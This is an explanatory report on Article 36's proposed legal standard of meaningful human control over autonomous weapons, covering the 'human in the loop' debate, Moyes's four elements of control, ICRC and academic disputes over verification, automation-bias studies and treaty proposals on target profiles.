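# Article 36's "meaningful human control" and the question of whether a human is in the loop

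## Where the phrase came from, and why a person in the loop was not enough

Meaningful human control is a proposed legal standard for weapons that can find and strike targets by themselves. It comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that campaigns against weapons it thinks cause unacceptable harm. In April 2013 it called for international law to require "meaningful human control over individual attacks". This demand concerns what a person knows and can decide about a particular attack, while the more familiar demand that a human stay "in the loop" concerns only the person's place in the events leading to a weapon firing.

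An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, uses sensor data to select and strike targets without further human action. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in armed conflict, already applies to such weapons. It requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians (distinction), to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality), and to take feasible precautions, such as checking what a target is. How these rules apply depends on circumstances. For example, a building may be a lawful target one week and a protected civilian object the next. The organization Article 36 is named after a related rule in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

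States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. They decide by consensus and can add protocols on particular weapons. One such protocol banned blinding lasers before anyone deployed them, which was an encouraging precedent for campaigners. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that in November 2013, 117 states agreed to hold a CCW experts' meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014.

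Campaigners already had a vocabulary by then. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", the organisation and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic sorted robotic weapons by the part a human plays:

- *In the loop*: the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- *On the loop*: the weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
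- *Out of the loop*: the weapon can do both without any human input.

Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if that person could supervise very little. It also doubted how effectively people can supervise C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The report classed C-RAM as automatic, which is less than fully autonomous, but it cited the writer Peter Singer, who said the operator has only half a second to use a veto. Singer thought few operators would challenge the machine, because they would assume it was more likely to be right. Psychologists call the tendency to trust an automated system despite contrary evidence *automation bias*.

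People tended to drop these qualifications when they used the labels in public argument. When Human Rights Watch (2013) welcomed a US Defense Department directive of November 2012, it described the policy as requiring a human "in-the-loop" for lethal force. The directive's phrase was "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is different and much less definite.

### A promise and a doctrine note

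Article 36 wrote its April 2013 paper in reply to the British government. On 26 March, Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control" (*Armed Forces*, 2013, in Hansard, the parliamentary record).

Two years earlier, the UK Ministry of Defence (2011) had taken a rather different view in Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, on unmanned aircraft. The note describes a drone that watches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. Legally, this is no different from an attack by a manned aircraft. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human. It said "this would be entirely legal", provided that the controlling system "appropriately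 assessed" the legal principles and that the rules of engagement allowed it.

The two statements do not strictly conflict, because Astor was describing what Britain would do and the note described what the law would permit. The ministry added in the next paragraph that such a system would be very hard to build and test, and that it had no current intention of developing weapons without human intervention in the chain of command. The note was also not settled doctrine. Shields, in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, explained that such notes do not go through the rigorous staff review that formal doctrine does, and the ministry later withdrew this one.

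Article 36's complaint still holds despite all that, because it was mainly that the words "human control" were undefined. In the same exchange, Astor mentioned naval defences that can run in automatic mode, and gave an assurance that naval personnel would always set the parameters. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, was blunter that June when pressed on how an automatic missile defence differs from an autonomous weapon. He replied that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element" (Hansard, 2013).

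On that reading the promise rules out almost nothing. Article 36 had already observed in *Killer Robots*, its April 2013 paper, that nobody imagines a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human setting some parameters of its mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Somebody always switches the weapon on and tells it roughly where to go, so if this counts as control, every weapon is under control and the minister's "always" is true by definition.

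Article 36 gave three requirements for meaningful human control and left room for more. The operator and the planners need *information* about the area under attack, why the system has suggested a given object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects in that area. A human operator should start the attack with a positive *action*. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be *accountable* for its outcome.

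This paper does not use labels such as "in the loop", although IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* used them when it reported on the campaign that month. Only the paper's requirement of a positive action is much like one, and that requirement applies to starting an attack, which may involve several objects, rather than to each shot.

The requirements follow from Article 36's view of the law. The ministry had written that proportionality and distinction would be hard for a machine to "solve". Article 36 thought this naive, since there is no formula for how much civilian harm is too much. In its view, the proportionality rule requires a person to make a moral judgement and take responsibility for it, and the law has force because people who could have broken it chose not to. A military lawyer could reply that the law's purpose is to limit who gets hurt, and that a machine which hurt fewer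 civilians would serve that purpose better. But this objection does little to help the British position. Article 36 argued that if the government thought existing law forbade weapons without meaningful human control, it could have no objection to a treaty that said so, and that if it thought existing law allowed them, there was even more reason for a treaty.

### The fire button

Article 36 made the argument against relying on a human in the loop seven months later, in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for the delegates who met in Geneva on 14 and 15 November 2013. *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2014), the group's briefing for the CCW's experts' meeting that May, updates the memorandum and repeats the passage almost word for word.

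No state is likely to defend a weapon that roams freely and kills people without reporting to anyone. So all states favour some kind of human control, but they disagree about what kind. An obvious proposal is to require a person's approval before the weapon can fire.

Suppose a person sits in front of a light and a button, with no other information. Whenever the light comes on, they press the button and the weapon fires. By the usual definition, this person is in the loop, because the weapon does not fire without their command. But they cannot tell whether the target is a tank or a school bus, do not know who is nearby, and have no basis for judging whether the harm would be excessive. If an engineer wired the light directly to the trigger, the weapon would fire at the same targets at the same times.

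A person in the loop may therefore control nothing that matters. Article 36 claimed only that a person in, on or "touching" the loop "does not in itself ensure" meaningful human control, and one counterexample, such as the button, is enough to prove that. The button example does not prove that the operator's place is irrelevant, or that approval is worthless when the operator can see what is going on. It also leaves open whether a weapon with nobody in the loop can ever be under meaningful control, which depends on how tightly people limit its targets, area and time.

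In the 2014 version, Article 36 said more about the information that the operator at the button lacks. It described what those responsible know about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's physical effects as a key factor in control. They need to know enough to predict what the weapon will do in that attack, because otherwise they cannot make the judgements IHL requires.

Human Rights Watch had seen that a person *on* the loop might be there in name only, and had dealt with this by reclassifying the weapon. Article 36 took a small but important step beyond this by pointing out that the same can be true of a person *in* the loop, which was supposed to be the safe category. If both labels need a further test of whether the human is really doing anything, that test matters more than the label. By November 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) was itself telling CCW delegates that there should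 always be "meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions".

### What the labels are still good for

The labels are short, and a minister, an engineer and a newspaper reader can all use them. An inspector could at least try to check whether a weapon fits one, by finding out whether it can fire without a command and whether anyone can stop it once it has started. The labels also help identify who is responsible. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note placed legal responsibility on the last person to issue the command authorising an activity, and that person is much easier to identify when each strike needs a command. "Meaningful" is more open to dispute, and the states in Geneva have argued over what it means.

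Article 36's argument is consistent with most of this. Its requirement of a positive action presupposes someone with the authority to act, and in both Geneva papers it wanted a commander to be able to suspend or cancel an attack. But the labels cannot serve as the standard, because they identify who has permission to say yes or no without showing whether that person has any grounds for either answer.

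The British government's later policy shows the difference. Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* quotes a November 2014 government statement that a human assesses every target in British operations and that a human authorises each weapon release. Authorisation establishes only that a human is in the loop. The assessment is more important, but how much control it provides depends on what it involves.

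### Approving what a machine recommends

For some years the operator with the light and the button was a thought experiment, but software that recommends targets has brought the case closer to practice. These programs, which armed forces call decision-support systems, sift intelligence data and propose people or objects to attack, and a human decides. Israel has used two of them, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza, and the United States has used its Maven Smart System in the war against Iran. None of these is an autonomous weapon, because a person approves the strike and so, by the old labels, is in the loop.

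In Article 36's 2026 statement *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot urged governments to stop using AI systems to recommend targets until international rules are in place. They want rules that would stop such systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, let people refuse the use of their personal data, and make states disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. They wrote that the pattern so far is "towards an increased volume of attacks with scant human evaluation".

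The statement gives no figures to show that the evaluation is scant, and the best-known evidence is disputed. Early press reports said Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept.

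The same three researchers ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with a military sample. In May 2025 they showed 236 US Army cadets at West Point ten pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadets then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

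In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could reveal the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as age, skill at the task and knowledge of AI. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 44 or 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure deserves less weight because they counted any failure to switch as a rejection, and the analysis has about as many trials as one would expect if it included cadets whose first answer the AI had confirmed.

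A larger study also failed to find the bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reprinted in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) reports that participants were *less* willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

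Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found a sharply contrasting result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They had 135 people act as drone operators in a simulation. Each participant saw a quick series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember which mark it had. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

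These studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model real military procedure. But one difference is directly relevant to the fire button. The cadets, who could still check the aircraft against a guide, mostly kept to their own judgment. Holbrook's participants, who had only a fading memory and no way to find out whether the robot was any good, gave way more often than not. That is roughly what one would expect if Article 36 was right to put information first.

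So the claim that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a computer suggests looks weaker than campaigners have often assumed. But the case against empty approval does not depend on that claim. An officer who distrusts a recommendation because it came from a machine still knows no more about the target. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, whatever their own inclinations. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a failure that scepticism at the console would not fix, in which the system filters out competing possibilities before the commander sees anything, then presents a single "best" target.

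None of these experiments tested the effect of target volume. Shereshevsky, who found no automation bias, considers the scale and speed of target production the deeper risk. He compares a human team that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces fifty in a day, and worries that armies will strike far more of what the law allows them to strike. For Article 36, the problem with such numbers is time, since somebody has to consider each of the fifty targets. The group argued in April 2013 that human control over autonomous weapons stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects.

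## What makes control meaningful: the individual attack and four key elements

If control fails when one weapon carries out several attacks, it matters where one attack ends and the next begins. In 2013 Article 36 said only that a single attack may include a number of target objects. Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, addressed the question in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper that Article 36 circulated at the CCW's experts' meeting in April 2016. Heather Roff and Moyes covered the same ground more fully in a companion paper for the same meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

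Both papers start from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second, illustrated by the fire-button case, is that a person who acts without understanding does not really have control. Together they imply that human control must be substantial, but they do not settle how much is enough. The first premise also reports an opinion without arguing for it, so it would not persuade someone who thinks a good enough machine needs no supervision. Moyes has a separate legal argument that might.

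### A judgement for each attack

Diplomats often ask whether autonomous weapons will be able to follow the law. Moyes thinks this is the wrong question, because machines do not apply legal rules. A weapon might strike heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, but then it is only running a process whose results a commander has tried to anticipate. The commander is the one with legal duties. From there the argument runs through Additional Protocol I:

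1. An attack must be directed at a specific military objective (Article 51).
2. An object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time (Article 52).
3. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must verify the objective, weigh the expected civilian harm against the advantage, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful (Article 57). These people are humans.
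4. So a human must make a legal judgement about each attack, on that objective and at that time, and must have enough control over the weapon to act on the judgement.

A machine therefore must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, and must not set its own military objectives.

This argument does not depend on how good the technology is. Better sensors might resolve the common objection that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, but they would not resolve Moyes's objection that programming the judgement into the weapon abrogates human legal agency.

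Moyes's argument is weakest where it moves from who has the duty to who must carry it out. A taxpayer is responsible for an accurate tax return but may leave the sums to an accountant or a computer program. For the argument to work, the targeting rules must be different, and Moyes points out that they require a case-by-case assessment in the circumstances of the moment. That requirement determines how specific the assessment must be and when it must be made, but it does not obviously mean that a machine can never make it.

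### How an attack could stretch

Moyes does not equate an attack with a single shot, but an attack must have some limits in space, time or concept, or the law cannot work. If commanders made legal judgements only about whole campaigns, they could approve a large operation because its overall results looked acceptable, even though it contained many illegal local actions.

Autonomy makes this more tempting. One commander might release a weapon against any tanks in a valley this afternoon, and another might release it against any tanks in a province this month. Both could call the result "an attack" and truthfully claim to have made a legal judgement about it. But the second commander would have very little idea what the weapon will hit, so that judgement would mean almost nothing, even though the legal rule requiring it hasn't changed.

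Roff and Moyes therefore tie control to the tactical level, the lowest at which someone must make a legal judgement. A general's orders for the wider campaign do not count as control over the attacks within it. They also think telling states to comply with existing law is not enough, because a state could comply by reading "attack" broadly.

Neither paper names a state that has done this, so the erosion is a prediction, but disagreement about what counts as an attack under IHL leaves room for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, discusses this disagreement in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. The paper raises the question of whether each strike by an autonomous weapon is a separate attack or everything after activation is a single attack. It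 also cites eleven states, including Britain, France and the United States, as holding that military advantage means the advantage from an attack "as a whole". The ICRC replies that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Strikes count together only if they are suitably related, as when several weapons destroy the radars of one air-defence system.

### The four elements

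Moyes lists four elements of control over an attack, beginning with predictable, reliable and transparent technology. A reliable weapon rarely fails, and when it does, it fails without causing the outcomes its users want to avoid. A transparent weapon is one that the people who use it in practice can understand. Roff and Moyes add that these users should be able to interrogate the system about its goals and reasoning, and that designers should have them in mind, not an ideal user in a laboratory. A weapon that uses machine learning can lose all three qualities if its behaviour keeps changing after activation. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them illegal already, because a user who cannot foresee what a weapon will do is in effect firing it without knowing what it will hit.

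The second element is accurate information about the aim of the attack, the technology and the context. Commanders need this even when a weapon is well engineered, because one that behaves predictably on a test range may not do so in a town. The aim includes any results the commander wants to avoid. Knowing the technology means knowing whether the warhead has a wide blast or a narrow effect, and knowing the target profile, which is the set of sensor conditions that will trigger a strike. The weapon may hit anything that fits the profile, even if the commander didn't intend it. The context includes whether civilians are nearby.

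Different people usually supply these pieces, but Moyes requires them to come together at some point in an informed judgement. That could easily fail to happen if, for example, the programmer knows what the sensors respond to and the local unit knows which trucks belong to farmers, but nobody knows both.

The third element is timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention. Someone must activate the weapon before the information about the area, such as who is in it, goes out of date. If the weapon will run for long, someone may also need to be able to stop it. Roff and Moyes would accept intervention by "another system, process, or human" where a weapon works faster than people can react, and they allow that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off might satisfy them. The ICRC is stricter and holds that a self-deactivation mechanism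 does not in itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions.

Accountability, the last element, covers more than the commander. An investigation would probably start with the person who activated the weapon, but the fault might lie with whoever built it, maintained it or supplied the intelligence. The prospect of punishment is also meant to make all these people more careful. But accountability cannot make up for a lack of control, because in law it often depends on control. As Roff and Moyes point out, commanders are liable for negligently failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes only if they had effective control over those subordinates. Roff and Moyes hope to avoid a gap in accountability by treating autonomous weapons as tools, not agents. Roff has separately compared the weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose handlers could be guilty of dereliction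 of duty if they failed to train the animals properly.

The 2013 paper called for information, action and accountability. The most visible change in the 2016 papers is a new element about technology, but they also give timeliness more prominence and extend accountability to the people who produce the weapon. A less obvious change is that the 2013 paper called for the operator to know why the system had suggested any specific object as a target, while the 2016 papers require information about the *types* of object the weapon will treat as targets. The newer requirement suits weapons that find their targets after launch, when no operator may ever see the particular object, but it is also less demanding.

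Roff and Moyes spread the elements over three periods. Before a conflict, control depends on design, purchasing and training. During the conflict, a commander weighs what the weapon is likely to do in a given place against the risks. Afterwards, courts and armed forces hold people responsible. A commander cannot make up for what designers left out, and nobody has agreed what kind of control designers should build in. Roff and Moyes cite the biologists who paused research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s as a case of scientists restraining themselves, but they doubt that weapons designers will do the same without an outside requirement.

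### Where the argument runs out

If a weapon strikes the individual vehicles of a group of fighting vehicles in a fairly small area that the commander knows about, one legal judgement might reasonably cover them all. If the same vehicles are spread over an ever wider area that the commander knows less about, at some point that judgement becomes too weak to count. Moyes concedes that neither existing law nor the four elements establish where that point is. Each element contains its own test of sufficiency, and Roff and Moyes expect states to set the thresholds by political choice.

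This is a problem for the proposal, because "meaningful human control over individual attacks" relies on the word "attack", which Moyes fears states will define too broadly. A treaty that used only this phrase would have the same problem. The four elements help somewhat, because the more broadly a state defines an attack, the harder it is to show that anyone had accurate and timely information about it.

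### Must a human verify each target?

The ICRC holds that an attack occurs each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, and that the attack begins when a human activates the weapon. Since nobody intervenes after that, humans must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, over the whole area and time in which the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes.

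Suppose a weapon destroys five radars in an evening. For the ICRC these are five attacks, all of which began at activation, and someone had to be satisfied in advance that each would be lawful. Moyes's rule forbids a weapon to go from one attack to another without a new human judgement, so for him it matters whether the five radars belong to one attack. The ICRC therefore defines an attack more narrowly than Moyes does, but lets a person judge many attacks at once.

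Judging in advance is hard when an object's status can change. The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which look much like trucks carrying fleeing civilians. It concludes that advance judgement is possible only under strict constraints, including limits on the kinds of target.

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the ICRC has put the judgement at the wrong time. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was verified. Besides knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives, the attacker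 must check whether this particular object is a rocket launcher or a lorry. When a weapon finds its own targets, nobody can complete the duty at activation because there is no particular object to check yet.

Sari's example is the Israeli Harpy, which circles an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on a match. Humans decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and how certain the match must be. The Harpy then gathers and assesses information and picks out the particular radar. On Sari's analysis, it is already performing part of the verification, and Article 57 does not reserve that work for humans, so the question is whether the machine does it well enough.

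The dispute can be read as a conflict between three plausible claims: the law requires a judgement about the specific target at the time of the attack, a human must make that judgement, and weapons that choose their targets after activation can be lawful. The ICRC relaxes the requirement about timing. Sari drops the requirement that a human make the judgement. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two legal scholars whom Sari cites, conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. Moyes can keep all three claims only if a "specific military objective" can be as loosely defined as a group of vehicles in a known area.

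Insisting on human legal judgement doesn't seem to require accepting Lieblich and Benvenisti's position, though Sari thinks it does. The ICRC asks users to make sure that whatever triggers the weapon, in the place and period of its use, will be a lawful target, which is more than deciding that a class of objects is lawful to attack. If a commander has good grounds to believe that only enemy warships could trigger the weapon in a stretch of sea, the commander also has good grounds to believe that whichever ship it hits is an enemy warship. Sari could reply that verification continues until the strike, so a forecast never fully completes it. But this makes a human check before the strike more important wherever one is feasible.

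Sari accepts much of that. If people can verify a target with more confidence than the machine, they must be involved, other things being equal. But "feasible" takes military needs into account, and Sari would allow an attacker to delegate all verification to a capable enough machine if human involvement would delay the attack until it had lost almost all its advantage. Article 36 would find this alarming, since speed is one of the main reasons to want such weapons.

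Proportionality is harder to delegate to a weapon. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot make the value judgements it requires, which leaves two practical options. The weapon can send information back to a human who decides, which is slow, or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which severely limits its usefulness.

### What a weapon review could check

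Some states thought they could avoid these arguments by relying on the legal reviews of new weapons that Additional Protocol I already requires. Article 36 (2016) gave several reasons to doubt this in another briefing for the April meeting. Fewer than thirty states were then known to have a review process. States need not publish their reviews, no international body oversees them, and only some reviewers consider human rights law. Most importantly, reviewers had no agreed standard of human control to apply. Moyes also objected that if autonomous weapons stretch the meaning of "attack", they weaken the tests that reviewers would use on them.

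Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the first GGE meeting that November, still gave weapon reviews a role. States would first accept a legal obligation to ensure meaningful human control, and national reviewers would then check new weapons against it. The group turned the four elements into questions for these reviewers. What else, including people, might fit the target profile? Can a commander know enough about where and when the weapon might strike? What does the weapon report back, and can the commander switch it off or change its instructions? Can the armed forces hold someone responsible for the weapon's technical performance as well as for the order to use it?

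Reviewers would have to look at whole systems, not just hardware. An armed drone under direct human control would need a new review if its owners connected it to a separate computer that chose the targets. A weapon might also need a new review if its software changed.

This addresses the complaint about the missing standard better than the complaint about secrecy, because the state that wants the weapon would still answer the questions, probably in private. The ICRC likewise supports rigorous reviews but does not think they can replace international limits. The questions also have no fixed thresholds for passing. Article 36 expected reviewers to weigh the answers together, so a weapon with a broad target profile, for example, might need a smaller area and a shorter time of operation than one with a narrow profile.

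## Limits on targets, area and time

Armed forces already make trade-offs like this one. In its briefing for the May 2014 experts' meeting, Article 36 described two existing weapons that select their final target without a person approving it.

A sensor-fused munition, such as the BONUS artillery shell, searches a patch of ground that a person chose when firing it. Its sensors look for a programmed pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. When they find a match, the munition explodes, driving a metal projectile into the object. The commander has no control after launch, and the munition strikes the first object that matches.

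Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, searches for targets with radar. Marsh (2014), in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, quotes a Royal Air Force description of it as "a fully autonomous, fire-and-forget, anti-armour weapon". The missile compares objects in its path with a stored signature, ignores cars and buildings, and destroys itself if it finds nothing suitable. Users can program it to start searching only after it has passed friendly troops, or to accept targets only inside a designated box.

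Nobody approves the final target in either case. By Human Rights Watch's labels, the human is out of the loop from launch, so both weapons fall in the same class as a robot that roams a country for a year. Article 36 thought the commander might still be in control. If the area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander can find out what else in the area might trigger the weapon, predict the effects, and decide whether the attack would be lawful. This commander may know almost everything that matters without approving any shots, unlike the operator with the fire button, who knows nothing about the shots he approves.

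Article 36 also wanted the commander to be able to suspend or cancel the attack. This is hard to reconcile with a munition that nobody can redirect after launch, so human control over such weapons depends almost entirely on the judgement made before launch.

That judgement can fail even when the area is tiny. Article 36 pointed out that a tractor, lorry or school bus might give off the same heat as an armoured vehicle, and that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects these munitions might mistake for targets. Even after watching a field all morning, a commander cannot predict the attack without knowing whether the weapon would treat a tractor there as a tank.

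British practice in Afghanistan suggests that in some places civilians and military targets are too mixed for a limit on area to be enough. According to Marsh, the rules of engagement there required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, so the Ministry of Defence urgently ordered a version of Brimstone that could follow a laser to a target that a person had chosen. Britain did use the radar mode in Libya in September 2011, when a salvo of 24 missiles destroyed seven or eight vehicles in a convoy. The air force used the missile differently in the two countries, apparently because the surroundings were different, though Marsh does not report what else was on the road in Libya.

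### What weakens control

Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), which reproduces the group's remarks in Geneva that April, lists four things that reduce a user's control over the effects of a weapon that finds its own targets:

- a longer period of operation;
- a larger area to search;
- looser indicators of what counts as a target;
- more people and objects nearby that match those indicators.

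In his 2016 paper for Article 36, Moyes warned against comparing weapons by area and time alone, although both are easy to measure. A large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land, so a wider area means less control only when the environments are equally complex. Marsh notes that anti-ship missiles, for example, often have ranges of over 100 kilometres, and some search for their own targets because the enemy ships will have moved by the time the missiles arrive. A search area large enough to allow for that movement might be reasonable in an empty ocean but reckless over a city.

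Time matters partly because people and vehicles come and go. Moyes added that the commander's intentions may change after the attack has started, so a weapon could do exactly what the commander asked for but no longer wants.

A simple calculation, which is this report's own illustration and uses invented figures, shows how area and time work together. Let *d* be the number of civilian objects per square kilometre that match the target profile when the search begins, and *r* the number of new ones that appear per square kilometre each hour. If the weapon searches an area of *A* square kilometres for *t* hours, the number of civilian objects exposed to it is:

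*A*(*d* + *rt*)

Suppose *d* is 0.2, or one matching civilian vehicle for every five square kilometres, and *r* is 0.1. A weapon that searches 1 square kilometre for five minutes exposes about 0.2 vehicles on average, so it usually exposes none. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours exposes 80, with 20 present at the start and 60 arriving later. Extending only the time would expose 0.8, and extending only the area about 21. Relaxing both limits exposes many more vehicles than relaxing either one because more vehicles enter the larger area during the longer search.

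The same figures can be applied to Moyes's example of a group of fighting vehicles spread over an ever wider area. If ten of them are in 1 square kilometre with an average of 0.2 matching civilian vehicles, a munition with one shot that is equally likely to come across any match first will hit a civilian vehicle about 2% of the time. If the same ten are spread over 100 square kilometres, that area also contains 20 matching civilian vehicles, and the chance rises to two in three, even though the commander's intention and the munition are the same.

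The formula measures exposure rather than harm. A munition with one shot can hit only one of the 80 vehicles, while a weapon with many shots could hit them one after another. The formula also leaves out people who don't match the target profile but are standing next to something that does, and a large warhead endangers them more than a single projectile. Finally, it assumes that arrivals rise in proportion to area. If vehicles could appear only by driving in across the edge, the bigger area would have fewer arrivals per square kilometre, and the total would be nearer 26 than 80.

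The formula also omits the age of the commander's information. Suppose the commander surveyed the small area six hours before the five-minute search. At the same rate of arrivals, and if nobody left, the expected number of civilian vehicles would be about 0.8 instead of 0.2. Keeping an attack short therefore helps little if the information behind it is old. The formula also treats *d* as known, but a commander may have only a rough idea of it, or none if nobody has tested what the weapon mistakes for a target.

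### From factors to rules

In 2019 Article 36 turned these factors into a proposal for a treaty. The proposal builds on *Target profiles*, a discussion paper Moyes wrote for Article 36 that August. The paper divides weapons into those that apply force to a "where and when" and those that apply force to a "what". With an ordinary artillery shell, a person decides where and when it should explode. With a landmine, a sensor-fused munition or a missile-defence gun, a person specifies a type of target, and sensors determine where and when force is applied.

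Every weapon that applies force to a "what" needs a target profile, and a profile never exactly matches what its users want to hit. The profile of a typical anti-personnel mine, one of the simplest, is anything that presses on it with a weight of more than 10 kilograms. This includes enemy soldiers, but also children and goats. Anti-vehicle mines commonly need more than 150 kilograms, but a skipping child can easily exert more than that, according to a study by sports scientists at Loughborough University that the paper cites.

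Narrowing the profile reduces such errors, but a very narrow profile may miss real targets. Armed forces therefore have a reason to keep profiles fairly loose. By the paper's standard, a commander need not know the sensor settings, but someone should have tested the weapon on more than tanks and told the commander what else will trigger it.

Article 36 published the proposal in November 2019 as a four-part diagram and three pages of text. It would cover every system that applies force based on sensor data when no human evaluates the data or sets the time and place of the strike. It would ban such systems if they target people or are too complex for anyone to control meaningfully, and put obligations on the use of the rest.

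This solved a problem that Marsh had raised in 2014. He argued that Brimstone met campaigners' own definitions of an autonomous weapon, so they would have to either persuade governments to give up a missile they valued or write a loophole for it. The 2019 structure needs no loophole, because the treaty would cover Brimstone and require its users to keep the search area small enough.

#### Why people are different

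If limits on area can make it acceptable to target vehicles, the same might be argued for people. An army could clear a strip of land of civilians, fence it, and let a weapon shoot anyone who enters. In *Targeting people*, a companion note for Article 36, Maya Brehm called this a "work-around" and objected that anyone found in the strip would in effect have to show that they were not a target, whereas the law requires the attacker to establish that they are.

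A more basic defect of the fence is that soldiers inside it can become legally protected, even if it keeps civilians out. Soldiers who surrender or are left defenceless by wounds are no longer lawful targets, but they may look much the same to a sensor. Brehm doubted that software could capture such categories, because they depend on value judgements about particular circumstances.

She also objected that the process itself, whatever its results, reduces a human being to data. This argument is harder to assess. The proposed ban would protect a soldier on foot but still allow a strike on a tank that kills its crew. Article 36 answers that objecting to profiling people as targets is different from objecting to every harm people suffer. Someone who isn't already persuaded by appeals to dignity will probably find the argument about surrender stronger. The ICRC (2026) also wants a treaty to ban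 weapons that target humans directly and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude civilian objects that an enemy has put to military use.

#### Too complex to control

The second ban is aimed at weapons whose target profiles their users cannot know. Article 36 gave the examples of a profile that changes after activation without a commander's approval and a profile produced by machine learning, where commanders do not know which features trigger a strike. Machine-learning software may confuse a target with something that looks nothing like it to a human, which makes its mistakes very hard to foresee.

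A complete ban on learned profiles would be a large demand, since machine learning is now the usual way to build software that recognises objects in pictures. Article 36 (2024) was more cautious in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, saying that whether a learned profile of an enemy tank is acceptable would depend on how the particular software works and how it affects the weapon's operation. This position is easier to defend, but it turns what looked like a clear prohibition into another matter of degree.

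#### Obligations on the rest

For weapons covered by neither ban, Article 36's 2019 note proposed that users control the area and duration of the search so that they can meet their legal duties. Under the proposal, users would make their judgement close enough to the time of the search that it is still relevant. They would also set the number of strikes the weapon may make in one attack, know what kind of force it will apply, and avoid using it where civilian and military objects matching the profile are mixed together.

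Article 36 was wary of one technical way round these limits that a manufacturer might offer, a weapon that also carries profiles of things it must *not* hit. If the weapon can recognise an ambulance and hold its fire, it might be able to search a wider area safely. But an ambulance with mud over its markings would not match the protective profile, and the law already presumes that objects are civilian without requiring them to look a certain way. Armies might also use such a weapon in places they knew little about, trusting it to avoid protected objects.

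The group proposed that commanders make their legal judgement as if the safeguard might not work. The safeguard can then save lives without permitting more attacks. But governments have less reason to pay for a safety feature that gives them no extra freedom.

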